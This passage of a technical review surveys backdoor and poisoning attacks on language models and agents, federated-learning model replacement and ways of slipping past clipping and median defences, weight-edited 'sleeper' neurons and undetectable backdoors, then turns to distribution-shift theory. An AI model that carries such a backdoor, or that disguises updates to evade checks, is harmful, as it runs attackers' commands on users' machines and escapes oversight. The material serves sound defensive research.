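Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned the name, and none otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had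 no such effect.

The name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model could learn to associate German with either. Clarke and colleagues propose that it mostly learns to associate German with the task, which is absent from the test questions. Clean examples of the same task rule out that association and leave only the name. This would explain why, with 30,000 training examples, the success rate was zero with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and zero again when all of them were.

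This does not overturn Souly and colleagues' result, because a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100, with the same total amount of data, lowered the success rate from 77.3% to 7.7%. Souly and colleagues also gave their Llama models one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, so those models always had the contrast that the number lists needed. In practice, someone who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone may find nothing wrong with it.

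The poison rate matters most when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Suppose training minimises a smooth loss and the poison rate is ε. The clean loss has zero slope at the weights that minimise it, so it rises with the square of the distance from them when that distance is small. The poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The damage should therefore be proportional to ε², and cutting the poison rate tenfold should cut the damage a hundredfold.

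Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove this and then report that real language models depart from it. They pretrained models at various poison rates ε and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was close to Cεᵃ, where a was not a whole number and both C and a grew with model size. They show that rare, extreme training examples can produce such exponents in a simplified linear model, and offer this as a hypothesis for language models. In either case the damage depends on ε, so an attacker has to write more text as the training set grows. Backdoors did not require this in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

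### Surviving post-training

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor is of little use to an attacker unless it survives post-training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models' pretraining data, then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Three of the four planted behaviours survived to a measurable degree: producing gibberish, revealing a confidential prompt, and favouring one product or false claim over another. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

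Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by fine-tuning their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose examples so well.

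Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a more demanding test on command-line agents, which are language models whose output a computer runs as typed commands. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine. They trained Qwen3-design models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on general and command-line tasks, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct commands.

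Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on a chosen organisation's computers, so the victim's own request contains it. The table shows percentage success rates after the last training stage, averaged over three training runs.

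| Model size (parameters) | Natural trigger, within 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Planted string, within 32 tries | Planted string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

"Within 32 tries" means that the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They argue that an attacker gets many chances because a deployed agent will meet the trigger repeatedly. The measure is reasonable from the attacker's point of view, but the risk to a user on any one occasion is the single-try rate, which for the planted string was below 2% even in the largest model.

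Repeated tries also help the attacker less than the single-try rate suggests, because the successes were unevenly spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same 10.9% chance of success per try, 97.5% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter models was 51.9%, so about half the prompts did not produce the command in any of the 32 tries. Differences between training runs explain only part of the gap. The best of the three runs had a single-try rate of 25.7%, which would give almost 100% within 32 tries if the successes were evenly spread, yet no run exceeded 83.5%.

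The backdoor was hard to see after pretraining but clear after supervised fine-tuning. In the largest models, the rate of success within 32 tries on the natural trigger rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent, and that clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor usable by teaching it that format.

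The poison was also more effective when written as plain statements than as imitation transcripts. The figures in the table come from documents that stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation transcripts in which an assistant obeys the trigger, which is closer to what earlier researchers had done. With these, the largest models' success rate within 32 tries was 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the planted string. A filter that looks for conversation transcripts would miss the plain statements.

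Ordinary tests did not reveal the poison. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they chose the right program for a command-line task 67.2% of the time, versus 64.6% for the clean model. The post-trained poisoned models never produced the harmful command on ordinary command-line tasks. A clean model never produced it, with or without a trigger.

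The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues tested the natural trigger in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is plausible. They tested the planted string in unrelated tasks, after removing any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks. They also ran the unrelated tasks without the planted string, but report no equivalent check for set-up requests with another organisation's file paths, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour depends on the path itself.

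### Does model size matter?

Souly and colleagues found that attack success hardly changed with model size, while Hu and colleagues found that it rose steeply. Their experiments differed in almost every other respect.

| | Gibberish backdoor (2025) | Command backdoor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (parameters) | 600 million to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Clean data | More for larger models | 100 billion tokens for all |
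| Poison | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | 0.1% of the data, about 100 million tokens |
| What the model must learn | Produce random tokens after a fixed string | Produce one exact command in unfamiliar requests |
| Time of measurement | During and at the end of pretraining | After three stages of clean post-training |
| Effect of model size | Almost none | Success rises |

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were better at retaining this behaviour through post-training, or at expressing it afterwards. Every model received the same amount of poison and the same amount of clean text, so this result can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or the poison rate matters. Immediately after pretraining, success did not rise steadily with model size. Within 32 tries on the natural trigger, it was 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from the smallest model to the largest, although the unfamiliar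 conversation format makes those figures hard to trust.

In a few additional runs, Hu and colleagues followed the earlier design more closely, fixing the number of poisoned documents and giving larger models more clean text. With 250 documents, the command backdoor failed in every model they tested. Their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, however, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A fairer comparison is their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, where success within 32 tries was between 0% and 1.4%. So an amount of poison that reliably creates a gibberish backdoor is largely ineffective at creating a command backdoor that has to survive post-training.

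With 50,000 documents, the success rate for the planted string was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the smallest, middle and largest models respectively. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary widely between runs. The 20.8% is higher than the rate in any of the three main runs at that model size, which used ten times as much poison. These results don't show whether the command backdoor also needs a near-constant number of documents.

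The two findings are therefore compatible. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend little on the amount of clean data, at least for simple behaviours, but it depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and on when someone measures that behaviour. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

Larger models are not always more vulnerable after post-training. They kept more of the planted behaviour in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but lost more of it in a study by Graf and colleagues. That study pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company or product over a rival, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the preference for the favoured name by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained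 in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest, even though the largest had been trained on about 20 times as much poison. Graf and colleagues' models were small, however, and a mild preference is very different from a triggered command.

### Frontier models, filters and real attacks

Neither result has been tested directly at the scale of the leading commercial models. The largest models in the two studies had 13 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. They expect these models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three model sizes. Many developers add a stage of training on carefully selected data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

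Filtering is the other large gap. Both groups put their poison directly into the training data, bypassing the filters that web text normally goes through. Graf and colleagues combine their own estimate with the figure of 250 documents to calculate that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million web pages, which automated tools could do. But the comments in their simulation averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, several hundred of them gibberish. A long comment full of random characters seems much less likely to get past a spam or quality filter. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite poisoned text, as some developers do with their training data. The rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims.

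Hu and colleagues' documents read like ordinary technical writing, so they might be more likely to pass a quality filter. At a poison rate of 0.1%, however, there would be roughly half a million of them, all pointing to the same web address. A developer who counted how often unfamiliar addresses appear next to commands might well notice this one, though nobody has tested either guess.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weaknesses, and six datasets now include checks that detect images that have changed since their addresses were listed. The later experiments did not target deployed models either, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned data to a finished product. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened,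 because ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor.

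## Poisoning weights and updates instead of data

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly does not have to predict how poisoned examples will affect training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, changing the weights directly lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with about 1 point for poisoning the data.

Researchers use "model poisoning" in two ways. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) applies it to any language model with a planted backdoor, however the backdoor got there. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, who introduced the term in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), used it for attacks that manipulate the model itself rather than its training data. The narrower meaning is more useful here because tampering with weights or training updates allows attacks that poisoned data cannot produce.

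### Replacing a shared model

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that never leaves its owners' devices. A typical use is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. In each round, a server sends the current weights G to a group of clients, such as phones. Client i trains the model on its own data, which gives new weights Lᵢ, and sends back the update uᵢ = Lᵢ − G. The server adds the average update to the shared weights. With 100 equally weighted clients,

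new G = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀)/100

Suppose an attacker controls client 100 and has trained a backdoored model with weights X. To make the new shared weights equal X, the attacker has to send

u₁₀₀ = 100 × (X − G) − (u₁ + … + u₉₉)

The attacker can't see the other clients' updates, but when the shared model has nearly finished training, those updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the attacker can ignore them and send 100 × (X − G). For example, if one weight is 0.50 and the attacker wants 0.70, an ordinary update of 0.20 moves the shared weight by only 0.002, so the attacker sends an update of 20 to move it by 0.20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the cancellation failed in practice, and it tunes the multiplier instead of fixing it at the number of clients.

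Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, with the training images divided among 100 clients and a multiplier of 100. The backdoor made the network label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. Unedited photographs can trigger this kind of backdoor. After a single malicious update, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients continued training. An attacker who only poisoned the client's data, and otherwise trained normally, failed in the same test.

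When attackers could take part repeatedly, those who controlled 1% of the clients did as well as those who poisoned the data of 20%. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 compromised clients were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. To match this, data poisoning needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) according to its results section. Data poisoning could hardly have been the stronger attack, because a compromised client can always submit the update that poisoned data would have produced.

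Scaling up malicious weights does not always help the attacker so much. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that multiplying them by 5 or 10 raised attack success only slightly and lowered the shared model's accuracy.

### Clipping and medians

The simple version of model replacement depends on one very large update, which a server can prevent in two ways. One is clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and X is a distance of 2 from G, the attacker's update has length 200 and the server cuts it to 1. The shared model then moves 0.01 towards X. Reaching X would take 200 rounds, even if the server chose the malicious client every time and no honest client's update moved the model away from X.

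The server can also use the median of the clients' values for each weight instead of the average. If 99 honest clients send values between −0.05 and 0.05 for some weight, the median stays in that range whether the attacker sends 20 or 2,000.

More careful attackers can get around these rules to some extent. Ten colluding clients need a multiplier of only 10 each, and *CRFL* (2021) designs its defence against attackers who scale their updates together in the same round. An attacker can also train a backdoored model to look normal by minimising

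α × [classification loss] + (1 − α) × [abnormality of the update]

where the second term stands for whatever the server measures, and α sets how much weight it gets. Even a multiplier too small to replace the whole model still gave good backdoor accuracy in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments. They also found that one robust rule, Krum, made their attack more effective. Krum keeps the single update that lies closest to its neighbours and discards the rest, so an attacker whose update wins no longer has to outweigh anyone.

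Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the clients' combined update. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also prevents the server from taking the median of the individual updates or checking them for outliers.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

A rule that discards outliers works best when honest clients have similar data, but federated learning exists largely because their data differ. Each client has its own distribution of inputs and labels, so there is distribution shift between clients before anyone deploys the model.

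In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word in the dictionary. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own text. Suppose 10 clients out of 100 use a dialect word and the other 90 never do. The 90 send a change of zero for that word, so the median is zero in every round and the model never adjusts the word's embedding, however well the 10 agree. If the server averaged the changes instead, the model would learn the word slowly. The median also blocks a backdoor whose trigger is a rare word, because most clients' data don't affect the weights involved. This is another case of the unused direction, except that honest minorities use it too. From the updates alone, the server can't tell whether the 10 clients share a dialect or are controlled by the same attacker.

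There is some experimental evidence of this drawback. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite earlier work in which median-based rules greatly reduced the accuracy of complex models when clients' data differed. In their own tests, differential privacy for clients, which combines clipping with random noise, only partly weakened the attack and also lowered accuracy on the main task. Overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the loss falls on unusual clients, though the dialect example suggests that it would fall disproportionately on them.

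Differences between clients also make attackers harder to detect. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, honest updates varied widely enough for a backdoored model to fall within the normal range. The 2020 study of tuned multipliers likewise found that attackers needed a larger multiplier when clients' data were more alike. A stricter filter would catch more attackers but also reject more of the clients whose data would most help the model generalise.

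### How many compromised clients are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that much of this research assumes unrealistically strong attackers. They found that federated learning was highly robust in realistic deployments, even with simple defences that add little overhead. But they concentrated on attacks that lower overall accuracy, which are harder than backdoors for the same reason as with poisoned data. Their finding is therefore compatible with the successful backdoor attack that used 8 of 80,000 clients.

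That number is still less alarming than it sounds. The server chose 100 clients per round, so it would pick one of the 8 about once every 100 rounds. To control the same proportion of a network of 10 million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 1,000 of them.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also considers model replacement less realistic than a slower attack in which malicious clients send backdoored updates over several rounds. It notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. *Curse or Redemption?* adds that privacy protections make it difficult to scale up an update, which seems to contradict Bagdasaryan and colleagues' view that such protections help the attacker. The effect depends on the protection, because differential privacy limits the size of each client's contribution, while secure aggregation by itself only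 hides the contribution.

Backdoors therefore look like the more serious threat to large federated systems, and clipping updates looks like a sensible minimum defence. Clipping only reduces the influence of honest outliers, whereas a median can remove it.

### Backdoored checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Many people download checkpoints that strangers have modified, and whoever publishes one controls the entire training process. There are no honest clients to dilute the attack, and the attacker can use a high poison rate without any drawback.

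Coding agents read files, run commands and edit software on a user's machine. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). In *Kerkoporta*, published the same month, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the machine to remote control when a trigger appeared in text the agent read while working.

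The backdoor itself did not always generalise well. When a sixth of the training examples were poisoned, it succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on new tasks like those in the training data, but only 32.7% to 63.4% of the time in unfamiliar software projects. Poisoning a quarter of the examples raised success in the unfamiliar projects to between 84.1% and 94.8%, while poisoning a twelfth or less never worked there. (Syros and colleagues count poison relative to the clean examples alone, so they report these rates as 25%, 50% and 10%.) Changing the software that runs the agent also affected the success rate. With the smaller model, one backdoor learned in Claude Code succeeded 97.0% of the time in Claude Code but 37.3% of the time in Codex CLI, which gives the model a different set of tools.

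Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, so Syros and colleagues added a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows scores on two coding benchmarks and the attack success rate in unfamiliar projects, all as percentages.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, clean | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
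| Backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| Backdoored, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, clean | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| Backdoored, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model, but the larger model's scores barely changed, and its recovery is visible mainly when runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. The clean training did not remove the backdoor from either model.

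The poisoned examples taught the agent to mention the trigger in its written reasoning before acting on it. Without those remarks, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% in the smaller model and zero in the larger. A user who reads the reasoning might therefore notice the attack, at least in models of this size.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted a backdoor without poisoned training. They looked for dormant neurons, units whose removal hardly changes a model's predictions, and rewrote the weights of a few so that they stayed inactive on ordinary text but together produced a harmful command after a trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter agent model, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons made the command appear in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones. Fitting the edit took only 23 example sessions.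 Zeng and colleagues describe a 27-billion-parameter model as equally vulnerable, but its success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The AI agent Claude Code had found the underlying idea on its own in February 2026. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

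Such a concentrated edit also stands out. A detector built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints without access to the original model, but it also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If 100 checkpoints in a public collection of 100,000 had been edited, the detector would flag about 91 of them and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would have been edited. When the original model is available, Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the checkpoint with it directly, because their edit makes large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes many.

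*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes that developers sign model weights cryptographically, as they already sign software. A signature would let users check that nobody has altered a checkpoint since its publisher released it, but it wouldn't protect them if the publisher is the attacker.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test with a feasible running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

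One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. This protects the backdoor only from testers who query the model without inspecting it, because the signature check is visible in the code or weights.

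The other construction is undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the weights and training data, but it works for a narrower class of models. In these models, the features computed from an input are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how the network combines them. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from properly drawn numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer.

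Poisoned labels alone can't create this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with m such examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

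The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and finding them may be the hardest part of the defence. It also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret rule, and those who control the weights or the randomness of training. Within those limits, it gives a principled reason to treat model poisoning as a separate and more dangerous threat.

A defender may not need to find a backdoor in order to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that removal is sometimes possible even when detection is not, provided the true labels have a suitable mathematical structure. Their methods draw on an older idea called random self-reducibility. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the true label f(x) says whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd or even. For any string r,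 adding bit by bit and discarding carries,

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r)

To evaluate a suspicious input x, the defender draws r at random, runs the model on x + r and r separately, and adds the outputs. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so neither passes a trigger in x to the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined output is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x contains a trigger. Taking the majority of three combined outputs, each with a new r, cuts that to about 0.1%.

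The defender needs an equation that relates the correct label of one input to the correct labels of random other inputs. The defender does not have to inspect the weights, and it does not matter how well the attacker hid the backdoor. However, no one has such an equation for stop signs in photographs or for the commands of a coding agent.

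## Distribution shift: its kinds, its bounds and its measured cost

The effect of distribution shift on a model depends on what differs between the clean source P and the deployment distribution Q. A distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which of four factors they change. P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y | x) is the chance that input x has label y. P(y) is the frequency of each label, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs that have label y.

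### Which part changes

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not, so Q(x) differs from P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Suppose a tumour classifier makes errors on 2% of pale tissue slides and 20% of dark ones, and a pathologist would give any slide the same diagnosis at either of two hospitals. At the first hospital, where 90% of slides are pale, the classifier's error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. At the second, where 30% are pale, it is 14.6%. If slides of each kind are otherwise alike at both hospitals, the developers can predict the 14.6% without labels from the second by reweighting their test set from the first. They count each pale slide a third as much (0.3/0.9) and each dark slide seven times as much (0.7/0.1).

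Reweighting fails if the first hospital has no dark slides to reweight. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) therefore assume overlap as well as covariate shift. Overlap means that every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. They call both assumptions strong and note that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically.

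In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same, so P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Suppose a certain pattern appears in 90% of scans from patients with a disease and 10% of scans from those without it. If half of all patients have the disease, someone with the pattern has a 90% chance of having it. If one patient in a hundred has it, the chance is only about 8%. Label shift therefore usually changes P(y | x) too. Knowing the new proportions is enough to correct for this, provided P(x | y) stays fixed. It may not, because an outbreak that makes a disease more common may also bring in milder cases.

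Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule P(y | x). In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' email and then serves a new user. They expect the filter to work if users generally agree on what counts as spam. The difficult case is a user who receives exactly the same mail as everyone else but regards a popular newsletter as spam. Unlabelled mail can't reveal this shift because the inputs haven't changed.

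In subpopulation shift, the data come from several groups and only each group's share changes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, contrast this with domain generalisation, where the deployment data come from groups that are absent from training, such as new hospitals. The distinction is less clear when a group is very rare in the training data. Changing the shares can also cause any of the other shifts. If one community uses a phrase as an insult and another uses it as a joke, a change in the mix of communities changes the probability that a comment containing the phrase is abusive.

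### Generalising and detecting

A model that generalises out of distribution answers correctly on inputs from Q, whereas an OOD detector flags inputs that seem to come from a distribution other than P. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) divides detectors into two families. Post-hoc methods check a trained network for signs such as low output probabilities. Other methods train the network further to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, which may require a large collection of OOD examples.

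When an input belongs to none of the classes a model was trained on, the best the model can do is detect it. For example, none of a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten classes is correct for a photograph of a house number. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift. Detection is unhelpful when the model still works on the new distribution. A classifier may handle another hospital's slides well, and a detector that flags all of them only creates work. Lin and colleagues describe a move in recent research towards detecting inputs that the model gets wrong, whatever distribution they come from.

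A detector that examines one input at a time can also miss a subpopulation shift entirely, because every input may be of a familiar kind. Only a count over many inputs would show that the proportions have changed.

### A bound on deployment error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse a classifier can do on Q than on P. It covers problems with two classes. For every classifier f in a class H,

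R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on the source distribution. The second, ½ d(P, Q), measures how much the two input distributions differ. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on inputs from P and how often it disagrees on inputs from Q. It does not depend on the labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single classifier h in H achieves. It is large if no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

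To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Wherever f is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than their rate of disagreement on P. On P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

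As a numerical example, suppose each input is a single number and H contains every classifier that outputs "yes" for inputs at or above some threshold. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct output is "yes" at or above 0.5. The trained classifier f has a threshold of 0.55, so R_P(f) = 0.05. The table shows three possible deployments.

| Deployment inputs | Correct threshold in deployment | ½ d(P, Q) | λ | Bound on R_Q(f) | Actual R_Q(f) |
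|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |

Two thresholds disagree only on the inputs between them. For deployment inputs between 0.2 and 1.2, the disagreement rate changes most for the thresholds 0 and 0.2, which disagree on 20% of training inputs and no deployment inputs. When the correct threshold moves to 0.8, the training and deployment errors of any one threshold add up to at least 0.30, so λ = 0.30.

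The deployment inputs are the same whether the correct threshold is 0.5 or 0.8, but the actual error is 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Only labels from Q can distinguish the two cases, so nobody can estimate λ without them. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiments they treated λ as negligible, because one good classifier of positive and negative product reviews should work for every type of product.

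### Why the bound is loose for deep networks

When the deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, although f makes no errors. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the distance reaches its maximum whenever classifiers in H can perfectly separate source inputs from target inputs. A class of deep networks can often do this. If some network in H can tell two hospitals' slides apart by their colour, the bound is useless, even if colour has no effect on the diagnosis.

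Estimating the distance from samples makes matters worse. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension V, Ben-David and colleagues add

4 × √[(2V log 2m + log 2/δ) / m]

for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. Suppose V were only as large as the number of weights in the small Inception network from the random-label experiments, about 1.65 million. With 50,000 images from each source, this term alone would be about 110.

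Even simple models can have this problem. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. When the training reviews were of books or DVDs, their estimate of the distance was well above 0.5, the error that guessing would give. The estimate was still useful for ranking product types, since training on more distant ones led to higher errors.

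Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 bounds of this general kind and mark none as fully computed in the paper that proposed it. Many, including Ben-David's, require a search over every classifier in H, which is intractable for neural networks. The researchers computed four bounds on two image tasks, one with digits and one with X-rays, where covariate shift and overlap held. All four exceeded 1. Some became informative when the researchers first trained the network briefly on part of the data, then measured its complexity by how far its weights moved afterwards.

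Rosenfeld and Garg took a different approach, which gives up some certainty. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with f on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's labels were the true ones, f's error would rise by

[disagreement with the critic on Q] − [disagreement with the critic on P]

They assume that the true labels are no worse for f than the critic's. If the deployment inputs in the example above lie between 1 and 2, the worst critic has a threshold of 2. It disagrees with f on all of Q but also on 45% of P, so the bound is 0.05 + 1 − 0.45 = 0.60, compared with 1.05 from Ben-David's formula.

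On 11 image datasets, a version of this bound held for 98.9% of the shifts tested and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four earlier methods that predict the error directly were closer, at 7 to 11 points on average, but underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. The bound held only 75% of the time for networks trained to make the source and target look alike, a weakness that Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted. Apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. It is best understood as a well-tested guess that the true labels are fairly simple. They also note that no bound on error under shift is possible without assumptions, so some guess of this kind is unavoidable.

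### Measured losses

Experiments are therefore the main source of information about how much shift harms performance. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people with three well-known image networks on twelve kinds of image degradation. People did better on almost all of them. Networks trained directly on one kind of distortion consistently beat people on that kind, but did extremely badly on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much the same to people, but training a network on one did not protect it against the other.

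Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS to study shifts that occur in practice. It has ten datasets from applications such as medicine and wildlife monitoring. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six of them after ordinary training.

| Task | What differs in deployment | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
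| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
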